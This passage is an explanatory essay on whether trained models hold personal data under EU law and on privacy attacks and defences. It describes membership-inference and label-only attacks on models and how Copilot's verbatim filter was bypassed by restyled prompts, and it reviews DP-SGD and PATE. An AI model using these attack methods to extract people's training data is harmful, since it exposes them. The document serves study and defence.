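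The Act may not apply to his loan, because it largely exempts data that federal laws on financial privacy and credit reporting already cover. A Californian may therefore have a clearer right to the profile a shop has built of him than to his credit score.

An amendment in force since January 2025 adds that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This shifts attention from a system's output to the system itself. For Alice, the amendment clearly covers a chatbot that can reproduce her phone number, but it is less clear whether it covers a scoring model. Such a model can output personal information, such as a score for Bob, but that doesn't make the score Alice's information.

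## Whether the trained model is itself personal data

Besides Bob's score, the lender's training produces a file of weights, and Alice may have rights over that file even if she has none over the score. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, describe what follows if a model is personal data. Storing, copying, sharing or uploading it would each need a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest. Alice could ask the lender what the model holds about her. Fines for the most serious GDPR violations run up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the file is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it.

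### Do the weights store anyone?

Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued in 2018 that a model could be personal data if attackers can use it to detect or rebuild training records. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) traces the debate since then.

In 2024 the data protection authority in Hamburg took the opposite view of large language models. It argued that training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations, and that the model learns only how likely tokens are to occur together. On this view, the model stores no personal data, so people have no rights over the model itself, though the GDPR still applies to training and to the system's inputs and outputs. A year earlier, Denmark's authority had compared models to statistical reports, which are not personal data if they contain only aggregate results.

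Nolte and colleagues reply that the format of information does not affect whether it is legally personal data. Nobody can recognize a face in the raw bytes of a JPEG file, but the photograph is still personal data. They add that a user can ask a language model about a named person, which nobody can do with a statistical report. They also say that an answer can be personal data even if it is partly wrong.

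They also edited the open model GPT-J-6B to give the US president's last name as "Macron" instead of "Trump". They take this as proof that the model stores personal data. It is weak evidence that a model stores data about someone like Alice, because a president's name appears in a vast number of training texts and hers may appear in only one. When they rephrased the question, the edited model still answered "Trump".

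The extraction studies, in which models wrote out real email addresses and passages from a novel, are better evidence. They make the Hamburg position hard to defend as a claim about language models in general. But most training text in these studies was not extractable, so they do not show that a model stores information about everyone in its training data. Nolte and colleagues accept this, and count a model as personal data only if someone could extract a person's data from it with reasonable means.

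The dispute doesn't arise for some scoring models. A nearest-neighbor model stores its training records, so anyone who has the model file has Alice's row.

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant for every person in the data. Developers can support a claim of anonymity by testing the model against attacks, but the EDPB warns that successful tests "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

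### Personal for one holder, anonymous for another

Extraction may be easy for one person and impossible for another, so whether a model is personal data depends on whose abilities count. *Identifiability, as a Data Risk* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) describes how the CJEU has dealt with this. German government websites recorded visitors' IP addresses, which only the visitors' internet providers could match to names. In 2016 the court held that the addresses could be personal data for the government, because it had legal channels for getting the names after a cyberattack. In a 2023 case about the truck maker Scania, the court held that a vehicle's identification number is personal data for a repair business that can link it to the owner, and then also, indirectly, for the manufacturer that passes the number on.

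The CJEU decided *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The court held that such data are personal for a given holder only if that holder has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. The SRB still had to tell the commenters which recipients would get their comments, because the comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them.

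By this reasoning, the lender's model could be anonymous for a software company that knows none of the borrowers, and personal data for a neighbor who knows the other four beekeepers. The EDPB adds two qualifications in its draft guidelines on anonymization. A cloud provider that only runs the model for the lender must adopt the lender's perspective, so it can't call the model anonymous on the grounds that its own staff couldn't identify anyone. And if the lender is likely to pass the model on, and cannot rule out that the recipient could identify Alice, the model is personal data for the recipient and indirectly for the lender.

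Removing names before training does not settle whether the model is personal data either. Suppose the lender gives its rows, without names or account numbers, to a company that trains the model in a closed environment. The rows may be anonymous for the company. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the finished model contains no more information about the borrowers than the rows did. A recipient with no more knowledge or means than the company therefore cannot identify anyone the company could not. The argument fails if someone who knows more, such as Alice's neighbor, gets the model, and anyone can get a published model.

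### The proposed change to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the legal definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under the amendment, data would not be personal just because someone could use them to identify a person. Stalla-Bourdillon notes that some scholars had long complained that the current definition is so broad that it turns data protection into a "law of everything".

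The member states objected, and their February 2026 draft removed the new definition (IAPP, 2026). A September draft proposed a narrower rule, under which coded data would not be personal for an organization that could not identify the people behind the codes (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*).

In October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). It would add wording on coded data and on when a person counts as identifiable (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. For now the definition is unchanged, and the principle that data can be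 personal for one holder and anonymous for another rests on the court's rulings.

### The No Inference criterion

The EDPB adopted its draft Guidelines 02/2026 on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. Brännvall and colleagues still treated the text as a draft in November. The law firm Sidley notes in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* that most of the text of such drafts is usually kept after consultation.

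Under the draft, a holder can safely treat data as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about her, or draw a certain kind of inference about her. Otherwise, the holder has to examine further whether anyone could identify her. The weights of most models contain no rows to isolate or link, so inference is the main concern.

An inference breaches the criterion only if it is specific and meaningful. It is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights and interests, and if it depends on the data under assessment and could not come from general knowledge or population data. For example, someone who reads that green is a popular color may infer that a man named Connor likes green. That inference is personal data about Connor, but the statement about green is not.

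The EDPB also gives the example of a bank whose past loan records, with identifying details removed, show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay. The bank concludes that a new applicant with those attributes is a high risk. Because the applicant was never in the records, the EDPB does not count this inference as meaningful, and the dataset can still be anonymous. The example concerns a table of records, but the EDPB applies the same criterion to AI models, which it describes as data aggregated to represent correlations.

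In another example, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal document shows that the five on one team earn €480,000 together. Anyone who has both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000, which is a breach.

It is seldom so easy to see how someone reached a conclusion using a model. For such cases the EDPB proposes the with-and-without comparison, which uses two versions of the data or model, one produced from the original records and one from the same records without those of the person concerned. If only the first version supports the inference, the inference depends on that person's records. If the original records no longer exist, the holder can instead try to show that the same inference could have come from general knowledge.

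### Alice and Bob under the test

The table applies the comparison to the lender's group averages.

| Inference | With the person's record | Without it | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender infers that Bob, a beekeeper, is a 20% risk | 20% | 20%, since Bob was never in the data | No |
| Someone infers that Alice, an office worker, is a 10% risk | 10.02% | 10.00% | No |
| A neighbor who knows that the other four beekeepers repaid infers that Alice defaulted | The score is 20%, so he can tell | The score is 0%, so he would not think so | Yes |
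| A tester who has Alice's record infers that she borrowed from the lender | The model's answer looks typical for a member | The answer looks typical for a stranger | Yes, if the tester can be confident enough |

The EDPB removes the records of the person the inference is about. Alice's default raised Bob's score from 0% to 20%, but that alone is not a breach, because the conclusion that Bob is risky is about him, not Alice. It becomes a breach only if someone works backwards from the score and learns something about Alice.

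The EDPB illustrates membership inference with a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club, from which someone can infer that a person named Alex is a member. The clinic's HIV model is a more serious case of the same problem.

The tester's confidence matters because the EDPB requires a result reliable enough for someone to treat the person differently. In one example, a method works out an employee's salary correctly, but the EDPB does not count this as a breach because the user cannot tell which of the many results is right. The same test result can leave one tester doubtful and another nearly certain, depending on what each knew beforehand, so the same model might pass for one tester and fail for the other.

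If one person in a dataset is identifiable, the EDPB treats the whole dataset as containing personal data unless the holder handles the anonymous part separately. Nobody can separate Alice's contribution from the rest of a network's weights, so if she is identifiable, the entire model could fall under the GDPR, even if none of the other 9,999 borrowers can be identified.

### The link to differential privacy

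In the EDPB's notation, D is the original data, D′ is the same data without one person's records, and A is the process that turns data into a release, which for the lender is training. Differential privacy limits how much the probability of any output can differ between the same two cases, A(D) and A(D′), and a membership inference attack tries to tell them apart in practice. Yet Brännvall and colleagues point out that the EDPB never mentions differential privacy in the guidelines.

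Brännvall and colleagues also identify differences between the EDPB's criterion and differential privacy. The EDPB's comparison concerns one person, one dataset and one inference, while differential privacy covers all people, datasets and inferences at once, so it guarantees more than the criterion requires. But the EDPB asks whether the two versions lead to a "significantly different" belief about the person, without giving a number. A lender that knows how much its ε allows an observer's belief to change still cannot tell from the draft whether that change is significant. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a value for ε.

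Differential privacy also accounts for the randomness of training, which the EDPB leaves out of its description. A lender making the EDPB's comparison would need to train each version many times to separate Alice's effect from this noise.

### Weights or answers

The EDPB's comparison needs two versions of either the model's weights or its answers, and the draft does not specify which. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a company that can either ship its model to business customers or let them query it online. A customer with the weights can copy them and run unlimited attacks, and the company can never take the weights back. An online customer gets only answers, and the company decides how many and in what form. But attacks can succeed even when the answers are only labels, and customers keep every answer they receive.

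In practice, testers use similar methods for both, because the best membership attacks need only a model's outputs. Under an idealized account of training, an attacker who knows the model's loss on Alice's record can judge whether it was in the training data as accurately as one who has the weights. This result does not cover other attacks, such as rebuilding training records from the parameters, and a membership test would not detect that risk.

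The choice also determines whether anyone checks strangers' scores for traces of Alice. A tester who examines the weights will submit Alice's own record. But if the lender's partners can score only their own applicants, they receive scores for people like Bob. The test for that situation would be the attack by Jagielski and colleagues that used only a teacher model's answers about other records, which testers do not normally run.

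Sweden's data protection authority considered a related question in 2022, when two healthcare providers wanted to train a model together while each kept its own patients' records and shared only weight updates. The authority could not rule out that each provider would gain access to the other's personal data, because a provider with the joint model and its own records could attempt membership inference. It limited this conclusion to that project.

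### Can a test show that each person is safe?

The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person. A membership test gets its statistical strength from combining results across many people, so a reassuring result for 10,000 borrowers is weak evidence about the risk to Alice.

Measuring how often the attack detects one chosen person over many training runs gives an upper limit on its success against her, but cannot show that the risk is zero. The limit also applies across models trained the same way as the lender's, so the one the lender releases may expose her more or less than the others.

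The comparison requires the original records, which data protection law encourages the lender to delete once it no longer needs them. If Alice complains after that, nobody can retrain the model without her record. Brännvall and colleagues therefore recommend testing before release, while the lender still has the data. They also suggest setting aside a random part of the records before training, to serve as the strangers in the test.

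### When false alarms hide a leak

Suppose a test wrongly flags one stranger in 1,000, and the lender runs it on 1,000 borrowers. At least one flag is then likely even if the model leaks nothing. Brännvall and colleagues calculate that the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only with four or more flags. If exactly one borrower is exposed, and the test always catches her, the total reaches four only 8% of the time.

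The table gives their results for other cases. The last column gives the number of exposed people the data must contain, on average, for the test to have a 95% chance of detecting a leak. This assumes that the attack catches everyone who is exposed.

| People tested | False positive rate | Flags needed | Exposed people needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 16 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 5 |
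| 10,000 | 0.1% | 16 | 13 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 118 | 36 |

The last column is close to

3 + 3.3 × √(N × f)

where N is the number of people tested and f is the false positive rate. The product N × f is the expected number of false alarms. No single rate makes a test useless, because the answer depends on how many people the lender tests and how few exposed people it needs to find.

If the lender tests all 10,000 borrowers at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the smallest group of exposed people it can reliably detect is about 13, assuming the attack catches everyone who is exposed. That minimum rises to about 26 if the attack catches half of them, and to about 130 if it catches one in ten. To detect a group of five, even with an attack that catches everyone exposed, the lender would need a false positive rate of about 0.0035%. Checking that the rate is that low would take the records of nearly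 30,000 strangers, which is more than many lenders have.

A lender can honestly report that it found no leakage even when its model exposes several borrowers. The EDPB's draft calls for companies to document their tests but does not require them to state how large a leak those tests could have missed.

### Validating the tests

Brännvall and colleagues want testers to validate re-identification tests before anyone relies on them, as other regulated fields validate their measurements. Drinking-water laboratories must use methods sensitive enough to measure a substance at 30% of the permitted level. A screening test for drug residues in farm animals may wrongly pass at most 5% of samples that exceed the limit. Developers of a privacy test would likewise have to establish the smallest leak it reliably finds, whether it tends to overstate or understate leakage, and how uncertain its results are.

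To check that a test works, testers need cases in which they already know the answer. Anonymeter's developers checked their software on artificial datasets into which they had copied a known share of real records. The risk it reported should have risen with the share of copies, and mostly did, but one of its three attacks failed this check on two datasets. For a trained model, testers can plant invented records in the training data and see how many the test finds. If it misses most of them, its failure to find Alice means little.

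Small choices in a test can change the result substantially. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an attack with 64 shadow models identified 12.9% of training records at a false positive rate of 1%. With eight shadow models it identified 9.2% or 2.7%, depending on how they estimated the spread of the scores. A company that wanted a reassuring figure could get one by training fewer shadow models. Brännvall and colleagues recommend that testers fix the attacks and pass marks in advance and work independently of the people who decide on the release. They also suggest comparing the upper end of the uncertainty range with the permitted level of risk, so that an imprecise result does not count in the company's favor.

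Brännvall and colleagues leave open whether documentation alone could be enough for a model as simple as a logistic regression with a handful of weights, trained on thousands of people. Warning signs, such as a large gap between accuracy on people in the training data and on strangers, can show that a model is probably unsafe, but their absence does not prove that it is safe.

Validation would make test results more reliable, but only within limits. A laboratory can trust that the next water sample will behave like its reference samples, but an attack that works on one model may fail on another trained on different data, and planted records may be easier or harder to detect than Alice's. Attacks also improve, so a lender that publishes a model after a sound test can't recall it when someone invents a stronger attack. Differential privacy also limits leakage from future attacks, though the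 limit is weaker when ε is larger. For a model trained with it, the guarantee gives an upper bound on leakage and a good test gives a lower bound. How much leakage a person must accept is a legal decision, and no regulator has yet expressed it as a number.

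## What privacy controls at deployment can and cannot do

The lender could control its model's outputs without retraining it. It can return decisions without scores, make the scores less precise, limit how many applications a customer may submit, or check a chatbot's answers before anyone reads them. How well these controls protect Alice depends on who sees the remaining answers and what they can do with them.

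### Hiding and blurring scores

Most membership tests use the model's confidence, which tends to be higher for people it trained on. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) changes the scores just enough to mislead such a test. The provider trains its own classifier to guess membership from a set of scores. For each query, it searches for a small change that keeps the top label the same but makes the classifier about equally likely to guess member or non-member. It applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a set limit. The same query always gets the same answer, because a customer who got fresh noise each time could repeat the query and work out the true scores.

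On records of places people had visited, this reduced the accuracy of attacks from between 65% and 81% to 50%, the rate for guessing. The average distortion was about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 2. In the lender's two-class model, a change that large would turn a 90% chance of repaying into 50%. Bob might still get his loan, but a customer who sets interest rates by the score would lose most of the information in it.

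Rounding distorts scores less and may protect very little. Jia and colleagues also tested an attacker who rounded every score to one decimal place. Without MemGuard, the attacker was right 72.9% of the time on the same data with rounded scores and 73.0% with exact scores. These models were badly overfitted, with 100% accuracy on training members and 60% on strangers, so the difference between the two groups was large enough to remain after rounding.

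The lender could go further and return only "approved" or "refused". Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, showed how much a bare label can still reveal. Their tester makes many small changes to a record and counts how often the label flips. Training tends to push the boundary between labels away from the records it uses, so a label that survives many changes suggests a member. For logistic regression with a 50% cutoff, the link is exact, because a record's distance from the boundary is

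log(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights. Anyone who can measure the distances can therefore rank people just as the hidden scores would.

The table shows how often testers guessed membership correctly when half the candidates were members. The single-label guess is "member" if the model labels the record correctly and "stranger" if it doesn't.

| What the model predicted | Single label | Exact scores | Scores disturbed by MemGuard | Labels only, 10,000 queries |
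|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main hospital procedure | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping style | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Type of places visited | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Income above $50,000 or not | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard never changes a label, so it made no difference to the last column. A test that uses scores should do at least as well as one that uses a single label. If it does much worse, as in the hospital data, the noise has weakened that test, but the information is still available. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend this comparison as a check on any defense that alters scores.

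The last row is closest to the lender's case, and there 10,000 label queries revealed no more than a single query did. That model's accuracy on training members and strangers differed by about 17 points. If the gap were 2 points, a guess about membership based on one label would be right 51% of the time.

*Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) describes HAMP, a defense that replaces every set of scores with a low-confidence one and keeps the label. The paper criticizes earlier defenses for using a constant amount of noise or setting the amount by a crude rule. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested random noise on models that flag harmful text. Small amounts weakened an attack that relied on fine differences in confidence, though the amount needed varied by model.

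HAMP's change to the scores keeps every label, so, like MemGuard's, it can't stop a label-only attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues make this point about every defense that only masks scores.

### Limiting queries

Label-only attacks usually need many queries, so limiting queries makes them harder. On small photographs, the tester needed about 2,500 queries per record to do as well with labels as with scores. Even with fewer than 100 queries, she was about 4 percentage points more accurate than with a single label. *OSLO* (2024) reports that earlier label-only attacks struggle to identify many members at low false positive rates.

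A query limit does little against someone who sees exact scores, because the likelihood ratio attack submits Alice's record to the lender's model only once. Hiding scores and limiting queries together protects better than either alone. But even one label can expose a memorized record. In the earlier example, where Alice's memorization score was 0.9, a single "refused" is about ten times as likely if she was in the training data.

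Customers can get around a query limit by spreading their queries over several accounts. Brännvall and colleagues therefore advise testers to assume more queries than one user could make. A limit low enough to stop a business partner from collecting thousands of scores about strangers would also prevent the partner's ordinary work.

### Filtering written answers

A chatbot needs different controls because its answers can contain Alice's data word for word. The obvious one is to block any answer that copies the training text. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot offers a filter that hides suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code.

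*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that Copilot could still reproduce well-known code with superficial differences, despite its filter against verbatim copying. Sometimes it was enough to change the style of the request, for example by using variable names in another language. In other cases Copilot itself changed capitalization or spacing, or made small errors, and the copied code passed the filter.

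To study the problem under controlled conditions, the team built a stricter filter for open models. At each step, it checks whether the next token would complete a run of ten tokens from the training data. If so, it picks another token, so no run on its list gets through. The filter made answers much less similar to the original text, but in some passages it changed only a few tokens and left a near-copy. Many of these failures were lists of numbers, which suggests that such a filter may not reliably protect phone numbers and account details.

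To keep the list small, the team stored only runs that occurred at least ten times in the training data. This took 1.6 gigabytes, while storing every run would have taken 40.5. The choice makes sense for most text, because repeated passages are the most likely to be memorized, but it leaves out a file that appears only once, as Alice's might.

The team also measured near-copies in unfiltered answers. Including them with exact copies as much as doubled the amount of memorized text found, so in the worst case a filter that blocks only exact copies would miss about half of the recognizable copies. The near-copy measure is imprecise, and a person might not consider every match a copy.

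The lender could also make its chatbot refuse questions about named borrowers, which helps when someone asks about Alice by name. But the prompts that got an email signature from ChatGPT and addresses from GPT-J didn't name anyone, and the callers who reached the Spanish engineer had been looking for pharmacies and other businesses. If a loan officer asks about Bob and the answer includes Alice's phone number, a rule about questions that mention Alice doesn't apply.

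KC and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that no filter for names or copied text would catch. A cancer survivor tells a chatbot that she fears the disease will return. National law allows her not to declare the old diagnosis to an insurer. Later the same chatbot, with its memory feature on, helps her fill in an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. The example concerns stored conversations, but information from training can also affect an answer without appearing in it.

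### What the controls leave in place

All of these controls change what a user receives but not the model's weights. If the model depends heavily on Alice's record before the lender adds a filter, it still does afterwards. The lender's own staff, its cloud provider or a thief may have access to the model without the filter.

Bob's score is the hardest case for a filter. When Alice's default raises the score of Bob, a beekeeper, from 0% to 20%, the output is a single number with no name, phone number or copied phrase for the filter to remove. The output would be the same whether the 20% came from hundreds of defaults or from hers alone, so a filter can't distinguish the two cases. Protecting her would require limiting how much the score can depend on her record.

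Answers also can't be taken back once the model has given them. Brännvall and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep old answers until someone invents a stronger attack, or combine them with data that becomes available later. If a partner already has last month's score of 0% and this month's score of 20%, rounding next month's score doesn't hide what those two scores reveal about Alice.

Query access has an advantage over released weights, because the lender can tighten the controls, retrain the model or withdraw the service as attacks improve. However, a retrained model is a new release, and its answers may reveal more when someone compares them with the old ones. Once the lender releases the weights, the recipient can skip any filter or noise that the lender's software applied, so the protection has to come from training. Testing against a stronger attacker than the lender expects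 gives some margin against recipients with more data or computing power, but perhaps not against a better attack.

Access controls carry some legal weight. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, if data is properly secured, only authorized users count as reasonably likely to get it. In one example, a research institute also considers accidental recipients and hackers, but concludes that someone who knows the patients personally is extremely unlikely to end up with the table. However, under paragraph 90, technical, organizational and contractual limits on access are "not by themselves sufficient to make data anonymous". The institute, or the lender, must still examine what the people with access could do, since one of them might know how the other beekeepers' loans ended.

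### Training with clipping and noise

Differential privacy does limit how much the output can depend on Alice. The usual way to train a neural network with it is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. In ordinary training, each record contributes an adjustment to the weights, called its gradient, and an unexpected outcome contributes a large one. DP-SGD changes each step as follows:

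1. The software draws a random batch of records and computes each record's gradient *g* separately.
2. It clips the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a limit *C*. Shorter ones stay as they are.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and divides by the batch size *B*.
4. It uses the result to adjust the weights and adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

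In symbols, the adjustment is

[Σ gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖) + noise] / B

Suppose the clipping threshold *C* is 1. An office worker who repaid as expected has a gradient of length 0.2, which clipping leaves unchanged. Alice's surprising default has a gradient of length 5, which clipping shrinks to 1. This limits her influence on the weights, and the added noise makes it hard to tell whether her record was used. The amount of noise depends on *C* and not on the number of records, so it distorts the update less when the batch is large.

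The guarantee usually has a second parameter, δ, which allows a small excess over the ε limit. For any set of outputs *E*,

P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(y) ∈ E] + δ

where δ should be tiny, such as one in a billion.

Clipping and noise reduce accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) summarizes results for CIFAR-10, where the best models without privacy exceed 99% accuracy. With privacy, the best accuracy was about 60% at ε ≈ 1, and exceeding 80% required ε ≈ 8. On a training set of 2,500 images, Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed an ε above 100 to match the accuracy of ordinary training, and an ε that large makes the formal guarantee nearly meaningless.

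They lost much less accuracy when they started from a network pretrained on other data and used differential privacy only for the new task. That is a good option if the earlier data are harmless. If they include people's records, the noise added later does not protect those people, as the experiments on fine-tuned models showed.

### VaultGemma

Google avoided that gap by applying differential privacy from the start of pretraining. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on the same 13-trillion-token mixture as Google's earlier Gemma 2. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each training step used about 518,000 text sequences to average out the noise added for privacy.

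The team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether the model continued them. It produced no exact or near copies, while every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy produced some. Differential privacy lowered the model's scores on standard tests, which the table gives as percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, no privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, from 2019 |
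|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's team estimates the loss at roughly five years of progress. Performance on trivia drops most, as one would expect, since limiting the effect of any one text makes it harder for a model to learn facts that appear in only a few texts, much as it does with private details.

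Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim. VaultGemma's articles were less accurate than those of the Gemma models trained without differential privacy. They also fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On the AI articles, 37.7% of its claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The drop at ε = 16 was not clearly significant.

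The noise spread probability over more possible next words, and the private models generated wrong words instead of leaving out what they hadn't learned. In a chatbot that answers questions about people, noise that protects one person could therefore produce more false statements about another.

### What a guarantee covers

Unlike a filter, differential privacy covers Bob's score. Che and colleagues prove that, at a given ε, one record can change the average value of any score between 0 and 1 by at most

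tanh(ε/2) = (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

where the average is over the randomness in training and δ is zero. They apply this to memorization, but the same reasoning holds for Bob's predicted risk, which the lender also computes from the model. Alice's record can move it by at most 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 46 points at ε = 1 and 76 points at ε = 2. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.9 points, so it rules out almost nothing.

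The guarantee protects whatever the developer counts as one unit. If the lender counts each row as a unit and Alice took out three loans, ε = 1 per row becomes ε = 3 for her, and an observer who starts at 50% could become 95% sure that she was a borrower. The lender can avoid this by clipping all of her rows together, since it knows which ones are hers.

VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. If someone's details fill one sequence that appears seven times, simple addition gives a guarantee of ε = 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. Che and colleagues show that the exact limit for repeated records is somewhat tighter than this, but the ε = 2 guarantee still doesn't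 cover a person whose details appear across the web.

A loose ε still protects secrets that are hard to guess, such as a random phone number, as the extraction formula showed. Modi and colleagues note that audits of DP-SGD have detected leakage within about 30% of the proven limit, which has mostly defeated developers' hope that the true leakage is far lower. Those audits plant records that are easy to detect, such as mislabeled ones. An office worker's record is probably safer than these, but the record of the only beekeeper to default may resemble them.

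Their method removes such unusual records during training, using only scores from the privately trained model, and they prove that this doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. In most of their audits, the measured leakage fell sharply, sometimes to almost nothing. They acknowledge that either the model leaks less than the theory allows or the audits need to improve. They also found that the effect on minority groups was mild when the groups were large enough or few records were removed. If Alice were the only beekeeper in a lender's training data, the method might protect her by removing her record, and Bob would then get a score that reflects no beekeepers.

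### Adding noise to each answer

A lender that never releases its model can add the noise when the model answers queries instead of during training. The guarantee then covers the answers but not the weights. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) studies this approach.

PATE, short for private aggregation of teacher ensembles, is the best-known method of this type. Suppose the lender splits its 10,000 borrowers into 100 groups of 100 and trains a separate model on each group. Each model predicts whether Bob will default, and the lender counts the predictions of default. Alice is in only one group, so her record can change at most one prediction. The lender adds random noise to the count and announces only whether the result is above 50.

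With the standard noise for ε = 0.1, the count is typically off by about 10 votes. If 8 models predict that Bob will default, the noise reverses the majority less than 1% of the time, but if 45 do, the figure is about 30%. The method is therefore much less reliable when the models are closely split. It would also hide Alice's effect on other beekeepers, since 99 of the models were trained without her record.

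Each answer adds to the total privacy loss. Under basic composition, which sums the losses, 100 answers at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 10, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 22,000. A more careful calculation gives a total ε of about 6.3 if the lender accepts a δ of one in a million. Either way, a lender with 50,000 applicants a year would soon exceed any meaningful limit.

PATE deals with this by limiting how many times the voting models are used. They label a set of cases that aren't private, the lender trains a student model on the noisy labels, and the student judges all later applicants. Using the student causes no further privacy loss, because the noisy labels are its only connection to the borrowers' records. Ordinary distillation leaked because the teacher's exact answers carried traces of its training data, whereas PATE adds noise to the answers before the student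 learns from them.

Several organizations can also combine their predictions without trusting the party that adds them up. In *Towards Distributed Privacy-Preserving Prediction*, Lyu, Law and colleagues (2019) add differentially private noise and encrypt the predictions, so that the central party learns only the noisy total. A group of hospitals could use this method to make a joint prediction without sharing patient records or models.

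### When an ordinary user is the only observer

The case for simple deployment controls is strongest when people outside the lender see little of the model's output. Bob sees only the decision on his own loan. He doesn't have Alice's record or thousands of other people's scores, and he won't train shadow models. Even an attacker who trains a few shadow models may fail, since Jebreel and colleagues cite work in which the likelihood ratio attack with two shadow models did little better than guessing.

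Ordinary users also find private information by accident. For example, a chatbot with many customers might reveal a phone number to just one of them. A filter that blocks exact copies would prevent many such accidents if its list includes passages that appear only once in the training data. Ippolito and colleagues consider such filters necessary but not sufficient, and they found that theirs did not make the models worse at other tasks.

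Differentially private training would have a bigger drawback here, because it might make Bob's score less accurate, especially if he belongs to a small group. For a lender that gives applicants only decisions, limits queries and has a model that hardly overfits, that is a lot to give up for protection against an attacker who may not exist.

If a clinic trains a model on its HIV patients and sells predictions to a partner that holds thousands of other patients' records, the partner has much of what it needs to attack the model through its answers about strangers. Identifying someone as one of the training patients would reveal her diagnosis. Filtering the answers or rounding the scores might defeat the partner's current methods, but only noise added during training or to the answers limits the leak no matter how skilled the partner is.

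## Consent, withdrawal and deletion from a trained model

Alice may be able to keep her record out of the lender's model by refusing consent, or have it removed later by withdrawing consent. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and people can withdraw it at any time.

### What Alice can agree to

Suppose the lender asks Alice to let it "use your loan history to improve our credit models". She can understand that purpose, but she probably won't foresee that another beekeeper's score could reveal her default. The lender can't tell her how likely this is, because it depends on who else agrees. If 40 other beekeepers are in the training data and all repaid, her default adds 2.4 points to a beekeeper's score. If there are no others, her default decides the score. The risk can grow after she signs, for example when other beekeepers withdraw or the lender sells access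 to a partner that holds thousands of applications.

A lender that trains with differential privacy can make a firmer promise when it asks for a borrower's consent. At ε = 0.1 for all of her rows together, it can tell her that including her record will change an observer's odds about her by at most about a tenth, whoever else signs up. Few borrowers would know how to interpret that number.

Alice's consent may also not be freely given. If the lender grants loans only to people who agree to the training, a regulator would probably reject the consent, because the lender doesn't need to train a model on Alice in order to lend to her. Many organizations therefore rely on the GDPR's legitimate interests basis, which lets them use personal data without asking if they need it for a lawful purpose and the person's interests don't outweigh theirs. Alice would then have a right to object, but the lender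 wouldn't need her consent.

### What Bob never agreed to

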